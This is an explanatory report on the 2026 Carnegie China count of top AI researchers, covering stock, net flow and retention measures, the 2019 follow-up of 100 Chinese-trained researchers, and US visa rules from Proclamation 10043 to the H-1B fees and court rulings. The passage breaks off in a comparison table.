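# The United States as the leading destination for AI researchers who change country: the 2026 Carnegie China study

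## What the study found and how to read it

In September 2026 Carnegie China, a Carnegie Endowment think tank, published *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a count of where the world's leading artificial intelligence researchers work. In 2025 China employed 41% of the researchers in the sample, the largest share, and the United States employed 34%. The study also compared where the researchers work with where they took their first degrees. By that measure, the United States had gained a net 2,145 researchers from other countries, while China had lost a net 1,729.

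Both results come from the same set of careers, and both can be true. A country can employ the most researchers because it trains many and keeps most of them, even if most researchers who leave their home country go elsewhere.

Suppose the world has two countries, A and B, and twenty AI researchers. Thirteen took their first degrees in A and seven in B. Later, three of A's graduates moved to B for work, and one of B's moved to A.

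| | Work in A | Work in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree in A | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| First degree in B | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Total | 11 | 9 | 20 |

A employs eleven people and B employs nine, but three of the four people who changed country went to B.

A country's *stock* is the number or share of researchers who work there, regardless of where they came from. A's stock is eleven, or 55%. The four people who crossed the border are *mobile researchers*, who work in a different country from the one where they earned their first degree. A country's *net flow* is the number of researchers from elsewhere who work there, minus the number of its own who work abroad. B gains two (three minus one), and A loses two. The *retention rate* is the share of a country's own graduates who work there now, which is ten out of thirteen for A (77%) and six out of seven for B (86%). A has a net loss and a lower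 retention rate, but it still has the larger workforce because it started with almost twice as many graduates.

If A trains three more researchers and they all stay, its share of the world's researchers rises from 55% to 61%, and B's falls from 45% to 39%. A's retention rate also rises, from 77% to 81%. But nobody has left B or come home to A, so the net flow is unchanged. A falling share therefore does not prove that researchers are leaving. This matters for the Carnegie figures because the previous edition, based on 2022 data, showed the United States well ahead.

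### Who made the study and whom it counts

Damien Ma and Binyi Yang published the study on 23 September 2026. Ma directs Carnegie China (The News International, *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*, 2026), which is part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institution (Stan, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, 2026).

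Damien Ma founded MacroPolo, a think tank on China's economy and technology at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, and led it from 2017 to 2025, according to *Damien Ma*, a short profile by Gavekal, a research firm he advises. MacroPolo published two editions of a "Global AI Talent Tracker", covering researchers from 2019 and 2022, before it closed in 2025. The Carnegie study is the third in that series, and Ma and Yang kept to the earlier method so that readers could compare the results across six years.

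The study's method starts from NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, a yearly meeting where AI researchers present new work. The 39th conference, held in San Diego and Mexico City, had about 26,000 registrations, according to its fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025). Having a paper accepted is much harder than registering to attend. Authors submit papers months ahead, and reviewers assess them. In 2025 the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions, just under a quarter, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

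Throughout the series, a *top researcher* is anyone who wrote or co-wrote a paper that the conference accepted. Ma and Yang call these people the "Navy Seals" of the field. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) more soberly describes them as roughly the top 20% of AI research talent, based on how selective the conference is. But the conference selects papers while the study counts people, so a doctoral student with a small part in one accepted paper counts as much as the head of a laboratory with ten. The study leaves out anyone who published only at other conferences or whose employer keeps its research private.

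Ma and Yang argue that staying with a single conference allows like-for-like comparison over time, covers the people most likely to advance the technology, and extends a record nobody else has kept. The papers accepted in 2025 had 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of about 40% of them. The exact number, 10,280, appears in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of an article Ma wrote for *The Washington Post*, published by 凤凰网, the Phoenix media group's news portal. Every percentage and net figure in the study describes those 10,280 people, not all AI researchers worldwide.

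Shares and rates can be compared between editions, but the raw net figures can't, because they also depend on the size of the sample. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) report in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that the first edition covered 675 researchers in all. No country could therefore have shown a net gain of 2,145 in that edition, however attractive it was.

### Origin means a first degree

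In the study, a "Chinese-origin" researcher is someone who took an undergraduate degree in China, whether or not they were born there or hold a Chinese passport. The same rule applies to every other country. Sheehan and Zhuang, who reused the first edition's data, call the undergraduate degree "a rough proxy for country of origin".

The proxy is practical because researchers list their degrees on personal pages and LinkedIn profiles, where MacroPolo's staff looked them up for the first edition. Few list their birthplace, and fewer list their nationality.

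In *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), a forerunner of the series, MacroPolo warned that it would count a person born in China who went to college in the United States as US-born unless it could find out where that person went to high school. The team expected this to make its count of Chinese researchers slightly too low. The rule can also err in the other direction, by counting an American who takes a first degree at Oxford and then comes home to work as a researcher whom the United States drew from Britain.

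The study assigns origin by where a researcher took their first degree. Kaiming He, lead author of a 2015 paper on image recognition that is among the most cited of the century, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took his doctorate in Hong Kong and now has tenure at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By the study's definitions he is of Chinese origin, mobile, and part of the US stock. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-founded the company World Labs, grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so the study would count her as American by origin and not as mobile. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) presents both as examples of Chinese talent, which fairly describes their lives, but the study would class only He as Chinese by origin.

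Yang Zhilin studied at Tsinghua, went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh for his doctorate, and returned to China, where in 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. Despite his years abroad, he would count as a researcher whom China retained, because he now works in his country of origin. A retention rate includes both people who never went abroad and people who left and came back, so a country can raise it by persuading researchers to stay or to return.

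The earlier editions sometimes used terms that did not match their own definition. MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) describes mobile researchers as "immigrants or foreign nationals", and the 2023 edition calls them foreign nationals, but neither edition used data on citizenship. A researcher who left Beijing after college, settled in California and became a US citizen decades ago is still counted as "foreign". *Foreign-educated* is more accurate, though it refers only to the first degree, and many of these researchers have American doctorates.

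The study's count of researchers working in the United States probably includes current graduate students. MacroPolo included them when it counted researchers at US institutions in 2020, and Ma and Yang kept to the method of the series. A Tsinghua graduate in the second year of a doctorate at Stanford would then count as working in the United States, although that student has not yet had to find a job there or get a work visa.

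### What the net figures measure

Ma and Yang write that the United States "saw a net gain of +2,145 researchers in 2025". This almost certainly does not mean that 2,145 more researchers arrived than left between January and December of that year.

The reason is that a country's net flow, the number of people who came from elsewhere minus the number who left, equals the number who work there minus the number who took a first degree there. People who did both are in each of the last two numbers, so they cancel out. In the example above, A employs eleven and trained thirteen, so its net flow is minus two.

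Ma and Yang do not publish this calculation for the real countries, but the shares they report are enough to make it. The United States trained 13% of the sample, and China trained 57%. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the shares working in each country to one decimal place, 34.2% for the United States and 40.6% for China. In a sample of 10,280, the United States therefore has about 2,180 more workers than graduates, and China has about 1,690 fewer. The published figures are 2,145 and 1,729. Rounding in the 13% and the 57% alone could account for the differences.

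The net flow compares where the same people were when they finished college and where they were in 2025. It counts a professor who moved to the United States in 1990 as well as a student who arrived in autumn 2024. It therefore reflects moves accumulated over decades rather than those of the past year, and would stay positive for years even if the United States stopped admitting researchers tomorrow.

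The two figures cover moves to and from all countries, so they don't show that China lost 1,729 people to the United States, though some of those people surely did make that move. Chinese graduates also work in Singapore, Britain and elsewhere, and the United States recruits from many countries besides China. Every move adds one person to one country and takes one from another, so net flows across the whole sample must add up to zero. The US gain exceeds the Chinese loss by 416, so all the other countries together must have lost about that many.

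A country's net flow also depends heavily on how many researchers it trains. China trained 57% of these researchers, so it would have to employ at least 57% of them to avoid a net loss, far more than any country does now. It could extend its lead as an employer every year and still show a net loss. The United States trained 13%, so it shows a net gain if it employs any more than that. Part of the gap between the US figure of +2,145 and China's −1,729 therefore reflects how many researchers each country trained, rather than where researchers would prefer to live. A direct count of the movers in each country is a better guide to the narrower question of where people go once they have decided to leave. In the invented example, that count is the three out of four movers who went to B.

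News coverage of the study has confused where researchers work with where they go when they change country. The Information reported that China had become "the top destination for elite AI talent" because more of its own researchers now choose not to leave, but researchers who stay home have not moved to a destination. The 41% figure shows that China is the largest workplace. MacroPolo used the term in the same loose way in 2023, when it called the United States the "top destination" based on where researchers worked. This did little harm then because the United States led on both measures. In 2025 China led as a workplace while the United States still led among researchers who changed country, so the term became misleading.

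Two weeks after the study came out, a New York Times story gave nearly the opposite impression from the headlines about China overtaking America. The story, reprinted in the Straits Times as *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), contrasts the many Chinese researchers in the United States with the few who have moved the other way. The headlines are compatible because this one is about recruitment from abroad, while the others are about the size of the workforce.

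The headline on the Chinese summary is misleading. In it, 凤凰网 reported that nearly 60% of top AI talent did its undergraduate studies in China and that "41% ultimately stayed in China to work" (in translation). The 41% is the share of all researchers in the sample, from every country, who work in China, but the wording suggests that most of China's own graduates left. The share of those graduates who work in China is a good deal higher, and the body of the article gives it correctly.

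## 2019 to 2025: two earlier counts and the later careers of 100 researchers

In the first edition of MacroPolo's talent tracker, published in June 2020, US institutions had more than five times as many top AI researchers as Chinese ones. In the next edition, which covered 2022, they had about one and a half times as many. China gained more ground on the United States between those two editions than in the next three years, when it took the lead.

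### The 2019 count

MacroPolo had already examined the 2018 conference and estimated that Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of the most elite work there (MacroPolo, 2019). According to a Paulson Institute press release, *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent*, Matt Sheehan, a fellow at MacroPolo, and Ishan Banerjee produced the count for the 2019 conference that later editions built on.

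NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019. The team drew 175 of them at random and looked up all 675 authors, as Sheehan and Zhuang describe. For each author, they recorded where the person earned a first degree and any graduate degree, where the person worked or studied in 2019, and the country where that institution had its headquarters.

US institutions had 59% of these researchers, Chinese institutions 11% and European ones 10%. But more of them had taken their first degree in China (29%) than in the United States (20%) or Europe (17%).

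Most of the Chinese graduates had left China, with about 56% at US institutions and 37% at Chinese ones. Among all the top AI researchers at US institutions, 31% had a first degree from the United States, 27% from China, and 11% each from Europe and India.

MacroPolo based some of its figures on where a researcher's institution had its headquarters and others on where the researcher worked. A researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would be "at a US institution" by the first measure and in China by the second. MacroPolo's chart of where Chinese graduates worked in 2019 used location and put 34% of them in China rather than 37%, a difference of about half a dozen people.

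MacroPolo also found that 88% of the Chinese graduates who had gone to graduate school in the United States had stayed to work there, while 10% had gone back to China. Only about one in ten researchers with a US first degree worked abroad.

For a random sample of 675 people, the margin of error on a share like 59% is about four percentage points either way. Here it is somewhat wider, because the team sampled papers rather than people, and co-authors often share an employer. The 48-point lead over China is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the 31% of US-based researchers who trained in America and the 27% who trained in China could easily be.

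### What had changed by 2022

MacroPolo's second edition used the December 2022 conference, which accepted 2,671 papers, nearly twice as many as in 2019. The acceptance rate was 25.6%, up from 21.6%. MacroPolo labelled the edition a 2023 update but launched it in March 2024, with the Paulson Institute's *Study Finds US Remains a Magnet for World’s Best and Brightest* (2024).

The US share of the sample had dropped from 59% to 42%, and China's had risen from 11% to 28%. Over the same three years, China's share of first degrees rose from 29% to 47% and the US share fell from 20% to 18%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*.

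The make-up of American laboratories suggests that Chinese researchers had not begun to abandon them. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that graduates of Chinese universities were 38% of the top researchers at US organisations in 2022. They had been 27% in 2019. MacroPolo put researchers of American and Chinese origin together at 75% of the US-based group, up from 58%, so those of American origin made up about 37% in 2022.

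Multiplying these percentages by the US share of the whole sample shows which researchers the United States had lost ground with. MacroPolo did not publish this calculation, which uses rounded figures from small samples and could be off by a few points.

| Researchers at US institutions, by country of first degree | Share of whole sample, 2019 | Share of whole sample, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 16% |
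| China | 16% | 16% |
| All other countries | 25% | 11% |
| Total (parts rounded) | 59% | 42% |

Chinese graduates at US institutions made up about 16% of the world's top researchers in both 2019 and 2022. Most of the decline in the US share came from the other countries, whose graduates at US institutions fell from a quarter of the sample to about a tenth. This was partly because the share of the sample trained in these countries fell from 51% to 35%. The proportion of their graduates who were at US institutions also fell, from about half to less than a third.

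China's rise came from its own graduates. Its share of first degrees grew by 18 points and its share of the workforce by 17, so almost all the growth in Chinese training became growth in Chinese employment. Chinese graduates working in the United States held steady as a share of the world total, but the United States gained almost nothing from the growth in their numbers.

MacroPolo found that mobility had fallen overall. It reported that 42% of its 2022 sample worked outside their country of origin, 13 points fewer than in 2019. That implies 55% for 2019, but MacroPolo's 2020 analysis gave 53%, so the fall may have been closer to 11 points. Mobility also fell among Indian graduates. Nearly all those in the 2019 sample had gone abroad, but a fifth of those in the 2022 sample were working in India.

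MacroPolo also reported small gains for Britain, South Korea and continental Europe as places to work, but these deserve less confidence. Researchers with a first degree from South Korea made up 2% of the sample in both years, or about 14 people in 2019. In *Regional Dives*, a companion page to the 2022 edition, MacroPolo cautioned that some regional samples were very small, with fewer than 35 top researchers for the whole Middle East.

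MacroPolo also looked separately at roughly the top 2% of AI researchers and found that the United States was still by far the leading place for them to work. The country also had 60% of the leading AI institutions.

### Two sets of figures for 2022

The 2026 Carnegie Endowment study gives different figures for 2022 than MacroPolo did. It reports that 46% of top researchers worked in the United States and 27% in China (The Information printed the more exact 46.4% and 27.1%). MacroPolo's shares, as Sheehan and Zhuang cite them, were 42% and 28%. The Carnegie study also puts the Chinese share of first degrees at 46%, compared with MacroPolo's 47%. Ma and Yang, who kept to the earlier method, present the 2022 figures in their main text without mentioning that MacroPolo had published different ones.

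The cause of the four-point gap is unclear. The gap is too large to come from rounding. Dropping people with incomplete records would tend to raise both countries' shares, but the Chinese share fell.

A switch between counting by headquarters and counting by location could better explain the difference. American companies run laboratories abroad, including in China, so a count by headquarters would tend to raise the US share and could lower the Chinese one. The US and Chinese shares would then be 46% and 27% by headquarters, and 42% and 28% by location. But Sheehan and Zhuang describe the 28% as the share at Chinese *institutions*, which suggests that MacroPolo's figures already went by headquarters. Counting by institution also raised China's share among Chinese graduates in the 2019 sample, rather than lowering it.

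Ma and Yang may also have corrected or reclassified some of the 2022 records. That would explain the change in the Chinese share of first degrees, which does not depend on how employers are classified.

Whatever the cause, the choice of figures affects when the American decline seems to have happened.

| Share of top researchers | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | Change 2019–2022 | Change 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
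| United States, using MacroPolo's 2022 figure | 59% | 42% | 34% | −17 points | −8 points |
| United States, using Carnegie's 2022 figure | 59% | 46% | 34% | −13 points | −12 points |
| China, using MacroPolo's 2022 figure | 11% | 28% | 41% | +17 points | +13 points |
| China, using Carnegie's 2022 figure | 11% | 27% | 41% | +16 points | +14 points |

By MacroPolo's figure, two thirds of the American decline came before the end of 2022, when ChatGPT set off the AI boom; by Carnegie's, about half did. The choice of figure therefore affects any argument that blames the decline on a particular policy or on the boom itself. Carnegie's is safer for comparing 2022 with 2025, because the same two people prepared the data for both years for comparison. China's rise is about the same with either figure.

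Ma and Yang also put the share of Chinese graduates staying in China at 57% for 2022. MacroPolo's 2022 edition had reported that more were staying but, as Sheehan and Zhuang noted, did not give the share. The comparable figure for 2019 was 34% or 37%, depending on whether one counts by location or by institution, so the share rose by at least 20 points in three years.

### What became of the 100 researchers

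Each edition samples researchers from a different year's papers. Comparing editions shows how the group has changed, but not whether any particular person stayed or left. To find that out, Sheehan, by then at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, and his colleague Sophie Zhuang went back to the people in the 2019 sample.

Exactly 100 of the 675 had a first degree from a Chinese university and were working or studying at a US-headquartered institution in 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where each of them was in 2025, using the same kinds of public sources as before. If a researcher held both a company job and a university post, as many in AI do, Sheehan and Zhuang used the affiliation listed on the person's new research. If the person published under both, they checked the person's own website to decide which came first.

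Of the 100 researchers, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were at institutions in other countries. Sheehan and Zhuang published the full analysis on 3 December 2025, about two weeks after the main result appeared in The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025).

Sheehan told KrASIA that America's success in keeping these researchers was "honestly quite surprising". Historically, around 90% of Chinese researchers who came for American doctorates had stayed long term, but after 2019 they had several new reasons to leave. They faced visa delays, a pandemic that cut travel to China, and a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. Other studies had found a sharp rise in the number of Chinese-origin scientists from many fields leaving for China.

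Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. Many had moved from a university to a company since 2019. More than half of the company researchers worked for Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or Tesla. Three of the 87 had founded companies in the United States.

Of the 10 who went to Chinese institutions, 5 became professors at leading universities, 2 took senior posts at large technology companies, and 2 founded start-ups, including Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI. Sheehan and Zhuang describe the returnees as unusually influential, so they could account for more than a tenth of the 100 researchers' eventual influence.

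### How much a sample of 100 can support

The team sampled about one in eight of the papers accepted in 2019, so the 100 researchers represent perhaps 800 people in the same position. If the sample is fair, probably between 79% and 92% of that larger group were still at US institutions in 2025, and between 5% and 17% had moved to Chinese ones. Sheehan and Zhuang do not give these ranges, which come from the standard formula for a random sample. The true ranges are a little wider because co-authors tend to belong to the same professional networks.

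Even the low end of the first range rules out a mass return. The sample is too small to support much finer conclusions. A different sample of papers could have moved the near tie between companies and universities several points the other way, and ten returnees are too few to show much about what kind of researcher tends to go back.

The 2019 percentages imply about 110 Chinese graduates at US institutions rather than 100. The percentages probably leave out authors whose first degree the team could not trace, which would explain the difference.

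Thirteen of the hundred researchers left US institutions in six years, or a little over 2% a year. Nobody ran the same exercise on an earlier group, such as a sample from 2013, so these data cannot show whether departures sped up. MacroPolo's 2020 analysis found that 88% had stayed after US graduate school, but that figure is not a suitable comparison. It is a snapshot of people at every stage of their careers, some of whom had only just graduated, and does not measure how many leave over six years.

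The method probably makes the group look more settled. The group excluded anyone who had gone back to China before 2019. Sheehan and Zhuang also compared only 2019 with 2025, so someone who spent three years in Shanghai in between and then returned to California would count as having stayed.

An institution counts as American if its headquarters are in the United States, so the 87 may include people who work for American companies in other countries. KrASIA reported that 87 "were still in the US", which is slightly more than the data support.

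### Keeping researchers and attracting new ones

Sheehan and Zhuang distinguish between America's ability to keep the Chinese researchers it already has and its ability to attract new ones. They saw signs that its ability to attract new researchers was weakening, though they call the evidence limited. The follow-up can measure only whether researchers stayed, because everyone in it had already come to the United States.

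A country can be good at keeping researchers from abroad and bad at attracting new ones, or the reverse. Suppose a university department has 100 researchers from abroad and loses 2 a year. It grows quickly if it also hires 10 a year. If it stops hiring, hardly anyone will notice the decline for several years, and a survey of the original 100 would find nearly all of them still there.

The two MacroPolo editions suggest that something like this had begun. In 2019, 56% of all the Chinese graduates in the sample were at US institutions. The shares published for 2022 imply a fall to between 34% and 38%, depending on which 2022 figures one uses. Neither MacroPolo nor Carnegie published that estimate, but rounding is unlikely to explain a fall this large.

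The follow-up makes it unlikely that researchers returning from US institutions were the main reason for the increase. Chinese graduates working in China rose from about 11% of the whole sample in 2019 to about 26% in 2022, but the ten researchers who had left US institutions for Chinese ones by 2025 were only 1.5% of the 2019 sample. Most of the growth must have come from people outside the group that Sheehan and Zhuang followed. Some had never left China, and others had studied abroad and gone home without first publishing at NeurIPS from an American institution. The published figures do not separate the two.

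Later evidence supports their concern. In the 2026 study, the share of Chinese graduates working in China had risen again, to 69%.

Sheehan and Zhuang see the danger as a long-term one. The United States built up its large body of Chinese-trained researchers over several decades, and if new ones stop coming, it will have to train or recruit others. Their data on 100 researchers offer only indirect evidence about how likely new arrivals are to stop, because all 100 had reached a US institution by 2019, the year before the US government barred some Chinese graduate students from entering the country.

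## 2020 to 2026: the US rules on who may come and stay

A Chinese citizen who has finished a computer science degree in China and wants to do machine-learning research in the United States will normally need a student visa for her doctorate, permission to work after she completes it, a longer-term work visa, and finally a green card, which lets her stay permanently. The process can take more than ten years. Between 2020 and 2026 the US government changed, or proposed to change, the rules at nearly every step, and the hardest step may come before she arrives.

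### Proclamation 10043

Doctoral students usually enter on an F visa, and many visiting researchers on a J visa. On 29 May 2020 President Donald Trump signed Proclamation 10043, which barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering on either visa, starting 1 June. He argued that the Chinese authorities used some Chinese students and researchers to collect American technology and intellectual property, partly for the military.

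The official text is in the Federal Register as *Suspension of Entry as Nonimmigrants of Certain Students and Researchers* (2020). It bars only people who meet all of these conditions:

- They are Chinese nationals.
- They want to enter on an F or J visa to study or do research.
- They are not coming for undergraduate study.
- They have a link to an organisation in China that "implements or supports" the country's "military-civil fusion strategy".

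The proclamation defines the strategy as China's efforts to acquire foreign technologies, especially "critical and emerging" ones, and divert them to military use. A link can be current funding, or a current or past job, course of study or research project at the organisation. The University of Massachusetts (2020) adds past funding in its summary for students, but the proclamation mentions only current funding.

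The proclamation names no organisations. The Secretary of State decides who falls under it, "in his or her sole discretion", so a graduate cannot look up whether her university bars her from entry. *Presidential Proclamation Bans Entry to the US*, from Boston University's international office, includes reports from students who thought consular officers were refusing people because of where they had taken their first degrees. If so, the university an applicant chose at eighteen can be enough for a refusal, whatever she studied there.

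Two university associations, the AAU and ACE, joined 39 other groups in asking the State Department for a briefing after hearing that officials were applying the order very broadly. They said the order was delaying students' careers and research projects.

The order does not apply to permanent residents, to the spouses of citizens or permanent residents, or to members of the US armed forces and their spouses and children. It also exempts people whose entry would serve the national interest or help law enforcement, and travel that the United States must allow under its agreements with the United Nations and other international commitments. It does not affect asylum claims.

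Another exception covers anyone whose field would not contribute to the military-civil fusion strategy. It may help a historian, but a machine-learning student would struggle to use it because her field is the kind of emerging technology the order is about.

The proclamation bars people based on both their nationality and their links to particular organisations, so the group it bars differs from the Carnegie study's "Chinese-origin" researchers. It does not bar a German who studied at a Chinese defence university, or a Chinese citizen who went to college in Ohio and has no such link. It also covers only F and J visas, so a Chinese researcher barred from doing a doctorate in the United States could do one in Singapore and later enter on a work visa.

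The order could also affect people who arrived before June 2020. Because it restricts entry, a student who went home for the summer could have trouble returning. It also directed the Secretary of State to consider revoking the visas of people already in the country. By autumn 2020 the State Department had revoked about 1,000 visas, according to the immigration law firm Law and Border. That figure excludes refused applicants and people who never applied because they expected a refusal, so it is a poor guide to how many researchers the order has kept away.

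Proclamation 10043 lasts until a president terminates it. Joe Biden's administration continued to enforce it, and it remains in force.

### Student visas and length of stay since 2025

In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Communist Party or studying in "critical fields". This went well beyond the 2020 order, Proclamation 10043, because it covered undergraduates and made what a student was studying in America a possible ground for losing a visa. Three months later Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, more than twice the number then enrolled. The conflicting statements made it hard for students to plan, and neither changed the wording of the proclamation.

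The State Department stopped scheduling new interviews for student visas for about three weeks in May and June 2025. When it resumed, it told applicants to make their social media accounts public so that officers could check them for signs of hostility to the United States.

The traditional rule lets foreign students stay for as long as they remain enrolled and follow the terms of their visas. In August 2025 the Department of Homeland Security proposed replacing this with a fixed period of no more than four years, after which students would have to apply for an extension. The department argued that open-ended stays made students hard to monitor and let some remain for years by enrolling in one course after another.

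A four-year limit would have little effect on most undergraduates. But an American doctorate in computer science commonly takes five or six years, so nearly every foreign doctoral student would have to ask the immigration service for an extension before finishing. The proposal would also cut the time graduates have to prepare to leave or change status from 60 days to 30.

### Work after the doctorate

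After finishing her doctorate, the graduate can work for a year under Optional Practical Training (OPT), an extension of her student status. Graduates in science and engineering can add two years. OPT requires no lottery, and it gives an employer time to judge whether she is worth sponsoring. It also gives her several chances at the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign employees, which most companies can obtain only through a yearly lottery.

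After an appeals court ruled against the government over H-1B fees in July 2026, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg reported that the administration was considering a $100,000 fee for OPT as well. The idea was still far from becoming a rule, but such a fee would affect graduates earlier than any H-1B fee. It could also affect universities if it covered new PhDs who take their first research posts on OPT. A company that pays an AI researcher several hundred thousand dollars a year might pay the fee, but a university laboratory seems less likely to do so for a postdoctoral researcher who earns a fraction of that salary.

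### The H-1B lottery

Congress allows 85,000 new H-1B visas a year under the main cap, 20,000 of them for people with advanced degrees from American universities. The total was still 85,000 on 1 December 2026, according to Business Standard's *H-1B visa cap* (2026), although one member of Congress wanted to cut it. Universities can hire outside the cap at any time of year. A company must first register the person it wants to hire, and may file a full petition if the government selects the registration.

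According to Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, the government picked registrations at random for years. A rule that took effect in February 2026 weights the draw by pay. The government sorts each job into one of four wage levels for its occupation and area. A registration at the top level is entered in the draw four times, and one at the bottom is entered once. The Department of Homeland Security argued that this would favour more skilled workers while leaving everyone else some chance.

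When it proposed the rule, the department estimated that a registration at the top level would have about a 61% chance of selection and one at the bottom about 15%, compared with 30% for everyone under the random draw. If a graduate gets three attempts during her OPT and the odds stay the same each year, her chance of being selected at least once would be about 94% at the top level and 39% at the bottom, compared with about 65% under the random draw. The department did not publish these three-year figures, which follow from its estimates for a single draw.

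A new PhD graduate with a large salary offer from a leading AI company should do well under this system, even in her first job. A start-up that pays modest salaries and makes up the difference in shares could find it harder to hire her, because only the wage counts towards the level.

The actual odds also depend on how many other employers enter. *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that registrations by large IT outsourcing companies fell by 92%. These companies compete with AI laboratories for the same 85,000 places, so the drop may have made it easier for an AI researcher to get one. A fall in total registrations is therefore poor evidence that fewer AI researchers are coming.

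### The $100,000 payment

On 19 September 2025 Trump signed Proclamation 10973, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), which required a $100,000 payment with new H-1B petitions. Employers had previously paid $2,000 to $5,000, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). The administration argued that companies had used the programme to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers. Business groups replied that the programme helped them fill jobs for which they could not find enough qualified Americans.

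The announcement alarmed banks and technology companies, partly because it was unclear whether it applied to people who already had the visa. Over the following days, the government said it did not. The one-time payment applied to petitions filed from 21 September 2025, and current H-1B holders could still travel and renew their visas. The State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* adds that officials revoked no visas under the proclamation.

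More detailed guidance came on 20 October. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which keeps a dated record of these measures, employers had to pay for someone who was outside the United States without a valid H-1B visa, but not for someone already in the country if the immigration service, USCIS, approved a change from student to H-1B status. Our graduate is working in California on OPT, so her employer would owe nothing extra, but it would owe $100,000 if she had taken her doctorate in Zurich.

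But her employer would have to pay if USCIS found that she was not eligible to change status from inside the country, perhaps because she had broken the terms of her student visa.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could waive the payment, but USCIS said that waivers would be "extraordinarily rare". To qualify, the worker's presence had to be in the national interest, and no American could be available for the job. Employment Law Worldview, a law-firm blog, adds that the worker had to pose no security threat and that charging the employer had to "significantly undermine" American interests. A laboratory could perhaps make that case for a famous researcher, but it would be much harder to make for a promising, little-known one.

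#### The court cases

Three groups of opponents sued within three months. A coalition that included a healthcare business, unions, schools and religious organisations filed in California, the US Chamber of Commerce in Washington, and 20 state attorneys general in Massachusetts. The judges in Washington and Massachusetts reached opposite conclusions.

Judge Beryl Howell in Washington upheld the fee on 23 December 2025 in *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Homeland Security*. She found that it fell within the broad power Congress had given presidents to restrict who enters the country. The Chamber appealed. At the appeal hearing in March 2026, two of the judges seemed uneasy with the government's argument that courts could not review the policy at all, according to Law360's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. DHS*.

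In Massachusetts, Judge Leo Sorokin struck the policy down on 8 June 2026. He held that the payment was in effect a tax, which only Congress can impose or authorise. He also found that the agencies had made a binding rule without first asking for public comment, had gone beyond their powers under immigration law, and had acted arbitrarily.

The payment requirement resumed four days later, because the courts paused Sorokin's order while the government sought a longer stay (University of Michigan, *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated*, 2026). On 24 July the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, refused the longer stay (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). The government had been able to charge employers for about ten months in all.

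A week later the Department of Homeland Security said it would stop collecting the fee while Sorokin's ruling stood, but would start again if a higher court lifted the ruling, according to Adams and Reese's *Yet Another $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee Update* (2026). The First Circuit had not yet decided whether Sorokin was right. Several summaries of the case are unclear about this. For example, Brown University told staff in *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026) that an appeals court had upheld his decision.

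The proclamation was due to expire in September 2026. On 18 September, Trump renewed it with the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) reports that the renewal runs until 21 September 2027. Sorokin's ruling still blocked the payment, and both appeals were pending at the time. Employers owe nothing under the proclamation unless the government wins in Boston.

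The same day, Trump told federal agencies to look more closely at H-1B employers that had laid off American workers, Law360 reported in *Employers See Moving Targets With H-1B Fee, And New Limits*. That could affect large technology companies that cut staff in some departments while hiring AI researchers in others.

Sorokin's ruling does little to help students barred by Proclamation 10043. Trump based both orders on the same sections of immigration law, which let a president restrict entry, but the 2020 order demands no money, so the argument about taxation does not apply to it.

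### The proposed $103,265 fee

In August 2026, while the courts were blocking the $100,000 payment, the Department of Homeland Security proposed a separate charge of $103,265. Its *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would require employers to pay the charge when they file any H-1B petition that counts towards the cap. Employers file only after the government selects them in the lottery, so they would not owe the charge for entering it.

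The department says the charge would recover some of the immigration system's costs. The money would pay for handling applications, checking for fraud and security risks, modernising computer systems, and running immigration courts, according to USCIS's *DHS Proposes Additional H-1B Fee* (2026). The government expects to raise about $8.8 billion a year, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. That is almost exactly $103,265 for each of the 85,000 places, so the government seems to assume that employers will still fill every place at the new price.

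The two charges differ by only $3,265, but they apply to different hires. Trump's payment applies to people hired from abroad, including by universities. The proposed fee would apply to companies hiring under the cap, even if the person had already spent six years at an American university. It would not apply to universities or, as Barnes & Thornburg note, to extensions and ordinary changes of employer.

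| Who is hiring whom | $100,000 payment (blocked by a court) | $103,265 fee (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Company hires a new doctor already in the United States | No, if USCIS approves the change of status | Yes |
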